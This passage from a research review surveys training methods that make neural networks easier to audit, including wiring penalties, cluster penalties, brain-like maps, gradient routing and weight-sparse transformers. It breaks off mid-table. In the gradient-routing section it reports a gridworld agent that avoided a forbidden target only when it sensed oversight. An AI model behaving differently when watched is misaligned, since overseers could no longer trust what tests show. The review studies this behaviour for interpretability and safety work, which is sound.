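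Clustering would help an auditor who has found one neuron in a mechanism, because the rest are probably nearby. But it does not show where on the grid to start looking. The distance penalty applies only to connections between hidden neurons, so it stays the same if the whole grid is rotated by 90 degrees or flipped. *Growing Brains* also does not compare the maps from different seeds.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

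In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agents moved around small grids. One task was to reach the correct one of two keys, and the other was to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The obstacle task also had a three-dimensional version. The network that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

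Soligo and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one, log(length × |weight| + 1), after subtracting a constant from the length. If the adjusted length is 1, two weights of 3 and a single weight of 6 have the same L1 penalty, but their logarithmic penalties are 2.77 and 1.95. The logarithmic penalty therefore favours concentrating computation in fewer connections, which should reduce redundant copies. After most of the training, they removed the smallest weights and finished training without the penalty.

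As the penalty grew stronger, the networks split into modules for different directions of movement. Swaps also moved each direction's inputs next to the matching actions. An automated method then identified the modules from their connections and from which neurons were active together.

Soligo and colleagues tested these modules by setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which should disable it. In one network, this cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In another, doing the same to a different module cut up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less separate, and disabling the left–right module cut left and right moves by only 42%. These tests are stronger evidence than a diagram because they show that the modules control what the agent does.

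The structure was also fairly consistent across seeds. In both obstacle tasks, the same directional modules appeared with every seed. In the key task, the networks took one of two forms, and in one of them an action lost all its connections. The structure was more consistent than in modular addition, probably because movement in a grid divides naturally by direction. A language model's behaviours may have no such obvious division.

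In separate experiments on each ingredient, distance weighting and swaps both made modules more isolated, but they made less difference as the penalty grew stronger. Only distance weighting made the modules defined by connections match those defined by activity more closely.

At the point where modules appeared, average returns (here the same as success rates) fell by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer, mostly because of the penalty rather than the swaps, unlike in Nainani's experiment. The final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters.

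As the penalties grew stronger, the agents' networks in the obstacle tasks also relied more on the goal's position, and eventually used no information about obstacles. This is a serious concern for safety work, because a penalty can make a network easier to interpret by removing the part that prevents accidents.

One experiment comes close to an audit. In the video game Pong, the sparse network kept a strong connection to the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so its position was a useful shortcut, but an agent that relies on it may fail against a different opponent. Soligo and colleagues then trained agents without this input, and these agents played only slightly worse. Other researchers had already found the same flaw with a different method, so this was not a blind test. The network also had only one module, so the example is better evidence about sparsity than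 about modularity.

### Larger networks

No published work appears to have applied BIMT to a language model trained on ordinary text, although Liu and colleagues suggested fine-tuning large models with it in 2023. Their transformer experiment shows some of the difficulties. Every layer shares the residual stream, so its coordinates need a single order that suits all layers. Neurons in an attention head can swap only with others in the same head, though whole heads in a layer can swap. Liu and colleagues also removed normalisation because it conflicts with sparsity, but large transformers generally need it to train stably.

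The computation for swaps may be less of an obstacle than the small experiments suggest. A round of swaps compares the weights once, regardless of how much data each training step uses. Language models process millions of tokens per step, so occasional swaps would probably add a small share of the total compute. It is less clear whether anyone could interpret the resulting diagram. Liu and colleagues say that drawing the connections is useful only for small networks, and that larger ones may need modules within modules.

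Recent research on distance penalties has mostly used small networks and addressed questions from neuroscience. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses real neurons' coordinates in recurrent networks, and *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) lets networks learn their neurons' positions. *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (2025) calculates every weight from the distance between two neurons. Moving one neuron therefore changes all its connections, which limits what the network can compute. These networks did worse than ordinary ones on handwritten digits.

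Two papers test related ideas in language models. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) shares BIMT's aim, but it restricts how attention heads exchange information instead of penalising long connections. Its model has 29 million parameters. In *TopoNets* (2025), Deb, Deb and Murty trained language models of up to 125 million parameters with a penalty that places neurons with similar responses near each other.

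## Experiments with cluster penalties and brain-like maps

BIMT groups neurons by penalising long connections. Researchers have also tried penalising connections between clusters, whatever their length, and training nearby neurons on a grid to respond similarly. Both approaches produce visible structure, but an auditor also needs to know whether the groups perform different functions.

### Measuring and penalising connections between clusters

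Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which each connection is as strong as the absolute value of its weight. They divide the neurons into clusters and score the division by its *normalized cut*, or n-cut. This is the sum, over all clusters, of

(connection weight leaving the cluster) ÷ (total connection weight of the cluster's neurons).

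Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, with weights of 4 from a to c, 4 from b to d and 2 from b to c. If a and c form one cluster and b and d the other, only the connection from b to c links the two clusters. The connection weights total 4 for a and 6 for c, so their cluster's total is 10. The other cluster's total is also 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of clusters gives 0.2, so on average a fifth of a cluster's connection weight leads outside it. Doubling every weight leaves the n-cut unchanged, so a network cannot lower it just by shrinking all its weights in proportion.

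The penalty uses the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, a matrix built from the connection weights. The k-th smallest eigenvalue is zero exactly when the network has at least k unconnected pieces, so lowering it should make the network easier to divide into k clusters. Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Because uneven weights produce some clusters by chance, the researchers compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

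| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty and pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The penalty alone lowered the n-cut, but shuffling the weights lowered it further, so the penalty seems to have made the weights more uneven without arranging them into clusters. With pruning, the arrangement of the weights also helped lower the n-cut. Even then, an n-cut of 5.51 for 12 clusters means about 46% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 59% after pruning alone. Accuracy fell by almost four percentage points.

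A method that takes less computation changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags and strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag. After normal training, simple networks were more clusterable and just as accurate. Neither method worked well in convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. An earlier version of the research, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes networks trained without a cluster penalty as "rather monolithic", though less so than random ones.

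### Clusters chosen before training

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) assign neurons to clusters before training starts. For example, they divide a layer of 64 neurons into four clusters of 16 and pair each with a cluster in the next layer. They measure clusterability as the share of squared weight that lies within these pairs, and they add a term to the training loss that falls as this share rises. If the clusters separate completely, only 1,024 of the 4,096 connections between the two layers remain.

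Separating the clusters is easy. In Pythia-70m, two rounds of fine-tuning raised the share of squared weight inside four clusters from 24% to 97%. With eight clusters, it rose from 12% to 95%.

Fixed boundaries show an auditor which neurons can work together in that layer, but not what each cluster does. If four clusters perform four different functions, there are 24 ways to assign them, all with the same penalty. Neurons within a cluster can also swap places.

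Golechha and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit for each image class by removing weights as long as performance held up. In a classifier of small photographs, the unclustered network's circuits were 33% to 90% larger than the clustered network's, with an average of 61%. For handwritten digits, the average was about 38%. Part of this gain may be automatic, because the penalty had already removed most connections between clusters. In Nainani's test of BIMT, an L1 penalty alone produced most of the reduction in circuit size, so clustering should also have to produce smaller circuits than sparsity alone.

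### Specialists or spares?

A cluster with few outside connections may not have a function that a person can name, so Golechha and colleagues switched clusters on and off to check. In the digit classifier, some single clusters contained nearly complete circuits for particular digits. An auditor could label these clusters by the digits they recognise.

The language model results are less encouraging. The team took text samples that the intact model predicted correctly and tested each of a layer's four clusters alone by switching off the other three. All four clusters failed alone on about 30% of samples in an ordinary fine-tuned model, but on only about 1% in the clustered model.

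Golechha and colleagues take this to mean that most samples need only one or two clusters, but their appendix supports a different reading. For many samples in the clustered model, only one cluster failed when used alone, so each of the other three was enough by itself. The clusters may therefore be redundant rather than specialized, or the layer may hardly matter for these samples, since the residual stream carries information past it. Either way, an auditor couldn't use this test to justify labeling one cluster "grammar" and another "facts".

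Spare clusters could even make ablation misleading. If two clusters can each produce a behaviour, an auditor who disables one and sees no change might wrongly conclude that it plays no part in the behaviour.

Clustering also appears to have left the learned algorithm unchanged in the one case the team checked, a small transformer trained on modular addition.

### Three ways to make a map

Brain-like maps, which researchers call *topographic*, come from neuroscience. In the brain, nearby neurons often respond to similar things. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, reproduced this in a language model the size of GPT-2 small. They placed the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP layer on a 28 × 28 grid and added a spatial loss for each layer:

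½ × (1 − correlation between r and d).

Here r lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is 0 if closeness perfectly predicts similarity, ½ if closeness and similarity are unrelated, and 1 if closeness perfectly predicts dissimilarity. To save computation, the team calculated the loss for five small neighbourhoods at a time.

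Rathi and colleagues also gave each layer its own random arrangement of units. Without this step, the model lowered the loss by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer, which they wanted to avoid because brains are not organised this way. An auditor might find a pattern that stays in place across layers more useful, since one map would then cover the whole model.

TopoNets apply the penalty to weights instead of activations. Deb and colleagues arrange a layer's neurons on a sheet, with each neuron's incoming weights stacked at its position. They blur the sheet by shrinking it to a third of its width and height and enlarging it again. The penalty is lowest when the original sheet matches the blurred copy, which happens when neighbouring neurons have similar incoming weights and so respond to similar inputs.

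*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) changes the architecture and adds no penalty. An ordinary attention head compares queries Q and keys K through the product QKᵀ. Topoformer uses QMKᵀ, where the fixed matrix M sums queries from neighbouring grid positions before the head compares them with a key. It also restricts each attention output to nearby values.

If the matrix M is invertible, queries and keys can still change coordinates together, so the model can produce the same attention pattern with or without a smooth arrangement. M therefore does not strictly force the model to form a map, and the maps of queries and keys must come at least partly from the implicit bias of training.

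### What the maps contained

Rathi and colleagues compared each unit's responses to verbs and nouns. They measured grouping with *Moran's I*, which is near 1 when neighbouring units have similar preferences and near 0 when preferences are scattered at random.

| Verb–noun preferences | With spatial loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of words | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Same words, after blurring the activations | 0.81 | 0.60 |
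| Concrete words | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Abstract words | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The blurring imitates a brain scanner, which measures many neurons at once. It raised even the ordinary model's score from 0.11 to 0.60, so the unblurred scores are better evidence of real grouping. By those scores, the spatial loss had a large effect on concrete words and a small one on abstract words. Brain studies have found a similar difference.

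A map can be smooth without having distinct regions. When Rathi and colleagues tested Topoformer on the main set of words, its Moran's I was 0.66 before blurring, higher than for their own model. But only about 11% of its units distinguished verbs from nouns at a statistically significant level, and the team found no verb or noun regions.

Binhuraib and colleagues tested Topoformer with eight sets of sentences. Units formed clear patterns on the grid according to whether they preferred animate or inanimate subjects, concrete or abstract meanings, and visual or motor meanings. Preferences for correct grammar were weak. Even for the strong contrasts, overall activity was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence, and the map showed only small departures from that shared activity. Binhuraib and colleagues acknowledge that the map's dimensions were not easy to interpret.

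Deb and colleagues found familiar visual categories in an image classifier. They measured each unit's preference for a category with a t-value, which is the difference between its average response to that category and to the others, relative to the variation in its responses. The maps for faces and bodies were similar (0.79), while those for faces and scenes were not (−0.41). The classifier also showed patterns for object size and for living versus non-living things. In a language model, the team estimated how far back in the text words still affect each neuron's response. Neurons with short and long ranges formed separate groups, and a third group fitted neither.

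All these categories came from earlier research on brains or language. The maps show that units with these preferences lie near each other, but they don't show which categories an auditor should look for in an unfamiliar region.

### A map of responses is not a map of causes

Two neurons can respond identically and have opposite effects. Suppose both have an activation of 4 on a prompt, and their weights to the same output are 3 and −3. Their contributions of 12 and −12 cancel, so ablating either neuron changes the output by 12, but ablating both leaves it unchanged. The TopoNets penalty would favour placing these neurons side by side, because in language models it acts on the incoming weights of MLP neurons and not on their outgoing weights. The wiring penalty in BIMT at least depends on the connections between neurons.

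Similar neighbouring neurons may also be redundant. When the spatial penalty was strong, Deb and colleagues could shrink the mapped layers of a language model by 80% with little loss in performance, which suggests that neighbouring neurons held much the same information. This redundancy could help an auditor who ablates a whole region, but it would make tests of single neurons less informative.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) come closest to a causal test of a map in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained transformers to classify images into 100 classes, using three strengths of a spatial penalty and three seeds per strength. For each of 20 classes, they copied the activations of the 16 units that responded most strongly to that class from an image of the class into the model's run on another image. They divided the resulting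 change in the output by the change from copying 16 random units.

| Penalty strength | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

With the strongest penalty, the units that responded most to a class had a larger effect relative to random ones. This held in all three seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant when the team compared one average per seed (p = 0.082). The much smaller p-value they emphasise comes from treating 60 combinations of class and seed as independent.

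Ranka and colleagues call these sets of units "topographic clusters", but they chose the units by activation, not position. The units were only 6% closer together than in the model without the penalty, and randomly chosen units would be 10.62 apart on average. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty changed which units matter, but not that the map can be used to locate them. Individual neurons did not become more selective for particular classes.

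The result is harder to apply to TopoNets because Ranka and colleagues used a different penalty. They penalised the squared difference between neighbours' weights, which a network can reduce by making all its weights smaller, whereas the TopoNets penalty ignores the weights' overall size. They also report that an autoencoder needed 11% fewer active features to describe the penalised model. This figure is unreliable, because they describe an autoencoder limited to 32 active features but report more than 1,100.

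None of these experiments used position on a map to find a mechanism or predict one. Rathi and colleagues and Binhuraib and colleagues compared responses to different texts. Deb and colleagues removed weights, but chose them by size or thinned out whole layers. In a proper test, researchers would use one set of prompts to choose a region, predict which behaviour depends on it, and then ablate that region on new prompts. As controls, they would ablate other regions of the same size and, separately, equally responsive units scattered across the grid.

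The maps also have no fixed orientation. As with the grid in *Growing Brains*, TopoLM's loss stays the same when a layer's map is rotated or flipped, so each map has eight equivalent versions. Rathi and colleagues trained one model with the spatial loss and one without, so their results cannot show whether verb regions would appear in the same place, or at all, with another seed.

### Choosing the location with labels

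*Gradient routing* fixes the location of a capability directly. The trainer labels some of the data and chooses where the network may learn from it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients at chosen points by a mask that depends on the label. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. The network still computes its output as usual, so blocked parts can contribute to the answer, but they don't learn from that example through the masked path.

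In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed them. The team routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the last 16, with an L1 penalty on all 32. A separate decoder trained on only the last 16 could reconstruct 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Results hardly varied across 20 runs. This is much better evidence of fixed placement than any map or cluster experiment provides, although the team had labels for all the data.

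Cloud and colleagues also trained a 303-million-parameter language model to represent "California" along a chosen coordinate of its residual stream. In layers 6 to 18, they let the gradients for predicting that word pass through only the first coordinate. After training, that coordinate aligned most closely with "California", and adding to it made the model write about the state. In an ordinary model, an auditor would have to search for the direction that represents California.

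The coordinate also aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed. They call this *absorption*. Their explanation is that once a region has learned useful features from labelled data, the model also uses them for related unlabelled data, which reduces the training pressure to learn the same features elsewhere. Gradient routing can therefore localise somewhat more than the trainer labels, which helps when labels are incomplete, but the trainer cannot be sure in advance how much more.

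Absorption is useful for removing dangerous knowledge. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They ablated those neurons, repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, and then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two virology documents. The loss on virology text stayed 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the loss calculation barely changed the result.

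But the model also used the region for ordinary text. After the ablation and before any repair, the loss rose by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on virology text. An auditor would have known where to look for virology knowledge, but could not have assumed that activity in the region meant the model was using that knowledge.

Another experiment resembles the problem of models that behave better when they are being tested. An agent moved around a small grid and could reach a diamond, which the trainers wanted, or a ghost, which they did not. The reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares were under oversight. With standard training, the agent avoided the ghost under oversight and went to nearby ghosts otherwise. Cloud and colleagues instead trained one module on labelled episodes that ended at the diamond and another on those that ended at the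 ghost. When they used only the diamond module, the agent behaved as desired even without oversight. With labels available 5% of the time, this method did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. The researchers call this setting simplistic, and the approach requires the model to still behave coherently with one module removed.

Gradient routing is also sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask. More fundamentally, the developer has to anticipate a behaviour and find examples of it before training. If nobody labelled attempts to recognise a safety test, for example, that computation could be anywhere in the network, unless it was similar enough to a labelled behaviour for that behaviour's region to absorb it.

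## Language models trained with sparse weights or activations

Unlike gradient routing, sparse training needs no labelled examples. It limits how many connections or neurons a language model can use, in the hope that people can understand the ones that remain. A *weight-sparse model* is trained so that nearly all its weights are exactly zero, whereas nearly all the weights in an ordinary, or *dense*, model are nonzero.

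### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. They chose in advance how many weights would be zero, which an L1 penalty doesn't allow. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the others to zero. For example, if a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the limit is two nonzero weights, it becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The next step can still change every weight, so a weight at zero can return if its absolute value grows larger than that of a kept weight.

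Training starts with a dense model, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. A smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights gave slightly higher prediction loss than the limit did at every level of sparsity.

Several other design choices help keep these models simple. At many points in the network, only the largest quarter of the activations pass through. The attention heads are very small. A separate dense table stores how often each token follows another, so the sparse weights don't have to. The results therefore come from several changes combined, although the team also varied weight sparsity by itself.

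### Twenty tasks and a way to find circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In others, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, open a file for reading or writing depending on its name, or continue a line correctly depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

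The circuits for these tasks consist of very small parts. A *node* is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate of the residual stream at the point where a component takes input from it or adds output to it. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the smallest circuit for a task, the team pruned the model as follows:

1. They gave every node a mask that is either on or off. If it is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. This is *mean ablation*.
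2. They trained the masks, but not the model's weights, to minimise the loss on the task plus a cost for each node left on. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve in its place.
3. They adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

They also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final outputs before measuring the loss, and said it was unclear whether this is justified.

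Circuits that reached any given task loss were about 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task. The circuits therefore passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. However, Drori (2026) argues in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that this pruning method can find circuits that differ from what the model does.

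Part of the 16-fold difference in circuit size probably arises because a sparse model has fewer edges to count. The team measured size in edges, but the masks remove nodes. Ten neurons that take input from ten coordinates have about 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps a handful in a sparse one, even though the number of nodes is the same. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace by hand, but the ratio overstates how much better the sparse model separates its tasks.

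Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, which is a problem for developers, who usually train for as long as their budgets allow. The team also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

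### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works in two steps.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign shows which type it is.

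Later, an attention head in layer 10 copies this information to the end of the string. A head copies values from the earlier tokens whose keys best match the current token's query. The first neuron's signal serves as the key, so the head attends to the opening mark. The second neuron's signal serves as the value, so the head copies a positive or negative number whose sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

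The head appears to use the same query at every token, one that matches quotation marks. To check this, the team held the query constant across the whole training distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's contribution, so a constant query is a good but inexact approximation.

The four main components (two neurons, one query–key channel and one value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find a circuit like this just by following the edges, without a set of test prompts. That would help in an audit, because an auditor often doesn't know which prompts would trigger a hidden behaviour. The components may also do something else through the other 32 edges. Even in ordinary training data, one coordinate in the circuit was positive inside double-quoted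 strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But the team picked this example because it was unusually clean.

### Counting brackets

The circuit for closing lists led to a more demanding test. It has three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends about equally to all earlier tokens, so it computes the detector's average over the text so far. The model uses this average as a measure of how deeply nested the list is.
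3. A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no signal. If the average is high enough, the model closes the list with two brackets.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the model can no longer distinguish it from the flat list at 10 tokens.

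Gao and colleagues predicted from this reasoning that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, closing them with only one bracket. They also put a code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. These are better tests than ablation because they leave the model intact and test it on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

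Dense models with similar abilities also failed on long nested lists, so an auditor could study a sparse model to get ideas for testing a dense one. However, the shared failure doesn't prove that the dense models also compute an average, because they might lose track of brackets in long texts for a different reason.

This description leaves out 283 edges between the six channels and the rest of the network, as well as 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons with another 1,217 edges. An attention head in layer 3 also does essentially the same thing as the one in layer 2, and another head in layer 3 copies the first result, which strengthens the signal. The team removed the copies and amplified the original to compensate. So even a model with very few weights can spread one computation over two layers.

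### The weaker cases

A third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where the program defines its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type from there. The circuit uses seven channels with 100 edges in total. The team thinks this circuit may be hard to understand without prompts written for the task, and that the bracket circuit would be harder still.

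Gao and colleagues interpreted only these three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. In harder tasks, concepts often remained spread over several nodes that also did other things. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, not just in whether they do, so an explanation has to account for that strength. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions.

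### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models need far more compute than dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect developers to train sparse frontier models. They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with a *bridge* before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back.

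Training the bridges adds two requirements to ordinary text prediction. The translated activations have to match the real ones, and a hybrid of the two models has to produce output close to the dense model's. Such a hybrid might take its first two layers from the dense model and the rest from the sparse one, or the other way round.

The team tested this on a dense model with four layers. They found a coordinate in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, gave the models a double-quoted string, and set the coordinate to its value for a single-quoted string. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a coordinate that indicates whether a line should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was smaller.

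Both examples are hand-picked, and the team calls them preliminary. They show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects its answer, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest building bridges only for narrow behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusal or deception, which would take less compute than explaining a whole model.

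Bridges also encourage the sparse model to put a computation in the same layer as the dense model does, because each bridge connects the same layer in both models. Weight sparsity alone doesn't encourage this. In principle, a developer could bridge several models to one reference model to give them a common layout, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Explaining one weight at a time

The circuits above explain what a few weights do on one task, but an auditor would also want to know what those weights do on other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a single weight has one short explanation that holds over the whole training distribution.

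They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where in a large body of text this changed the model's predictions most. They gave the passages for each weight to another language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each describing when the weight matters. According to one function, a weight in the code model from Gao and colleagues matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

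Each description then has to pass two checks. *Recovery* is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight is active only where the description applies. *Inverse* is the share that returns when the weight is active only where it does not apply. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010:

| Where the weight is active | Loss | Share of the effect that returns |
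|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.0000 | 1 |
| Nowhere | 2.0010 | 0 |
| Only where the description applies | 2.0001 | 0.9 (recovery) |
| Only where it does not apply | 2.0009 | 0.1 (inverse) |

A description passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without the last condition, a description that fits nearly everything would pass the recovery check.

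Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose the best description on one sample of text and tested it on others. In the strictest version, the average score over ten new samples had to be reliably high. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
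| Dense story model from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture and training data. The sparse one had about six times as many explainable weights by the strictest test. The four models ranked in the same order with different pass marks and with four language models writing the descriptions, although the choice of language model changed the percentages by up to 30 points.

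Some of the gap may arise because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to measure. For Pythia, less than half of the variation in scores between weights was consistent from one sample of text to another, compared with 85–90% for the sparse models. The method might therefore miss good explanations for groups of weights in a dense model.

The percentages are also low in absolute terms. Even among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter passed. However, descriptions of individual weights can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the code model seems to detect numbers, but some of its nine input weights respond to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit ones.

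The descriptions specify when a weight matters, but not what it does. Most are lists of tokens or simple rules about neighbouring words, which can describe the word "import" but hardly a prompt that looks like a safety test. The method is therefore least likely to explain the weights an auditor would most want to understand.

### Sparse activations

Another approach leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but a *TopK* rule keeps only the eight largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero. The block's output is therefore a sum of eight neurons' contributions.

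To measure how interpretable the neurons are, the team used an automated score called AutoInterp. A language model first describes what a neuron responds to, based on the texts that activate it most. Using only that description, it then has to say which of 20 new texts activate the neuron. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The scores below are averages over 100 neurons:

| Model | Neurons per MLP block | AutoInterp score |
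|---|---|---|
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| TopK, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense model with the same width shows that extra neurons account for only a small part of the improvement. The team also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found that each responded to a specific concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

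The circuits were small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave the next word, "eat", 95% of its original probability, and ablating them left it with 20%. In the terms of the first section, sufficiency was 0.95 and necessity 0.8. The team repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95%, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits explains a single prompt, which is easier than explaining a whole task.

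Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study why dense neurons are hard to interpret. They trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks, which has eight times as many. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron mixed body parts, verbs after "they", repetition and expressions of time. This fits the idea of superposition, although the dense block was trained to imitate a sparse one rather than to predict text.

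Special training would be less useful if an auditor could interpret a dense model well afterwards with a sparse autoencoder. The team could test how well this works because the true neurons are known here. They trained an autoencoder on one block's outputs, with exactly the right number of features and the right number active at a time. The average similarity between a true neuron's output direction and its closest match was only 0.465, where 1 is perfect. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, reached 0.709. Neither tool fully recovered the neurons, which an auditor could read directly from the sparse model.

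The TopK rule applies only to MLP neurons. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse instead. They started with trained models and gave each link between two tokens a gate that can be open or closed. Further training minimised the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a target. In GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, fewer than 0.5% of the links stayed open. The circuits they found had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. OLMo is much larger than the other models in this section, but the method does little to explain individual neurons. The penalty counts links in every layer equally, so it does not favour any particular location.

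### Which kind of canonical form?

Weight sparsity helps fix canonical coordinates. Like an L1 penalty, it favours features that line up with coordinates, because rotating the residual stream of a sparse model would make most of its zero weights nonzero. A TopK rule has a similar effect on neurons, because a rotation would change how many are active.

Neither rule fixes the order of neurons, however. The string-closing circuit depends on neurons 985 and 460, but these numbers are arbitrary. An auditor can still recognise a neuron by its connections.

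Canonical placement is a harder problem. Each weight matrix has the same fraction of nonzero weights, so a connection counts the same toward the limit in layer 2 as in layer 20. The rule also gives every layer some nonzero weights, which works against emptying layers. One computation can still occupy two layers, as the duplicated bracket counter shows. The limit only partly constrains the choice of algorithm, because it favours methods that need few connections, and several methods may need about equally few.

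The most direct comparison across seeds comes from Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained eight-layer transformers with 416 million parameters to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They used five levels of weight sparsity and three seeds for each. After extracting circuits, they sorted the connections into groups by layer, by type of component and by whether simpler proofs used the same parts. They then compared the ten most important groups in each pair of models. The overlap is the number of groups that both models share, divided by the number that appear in either:

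| Weights set to zero | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|
| None (dense) | 0.36 |
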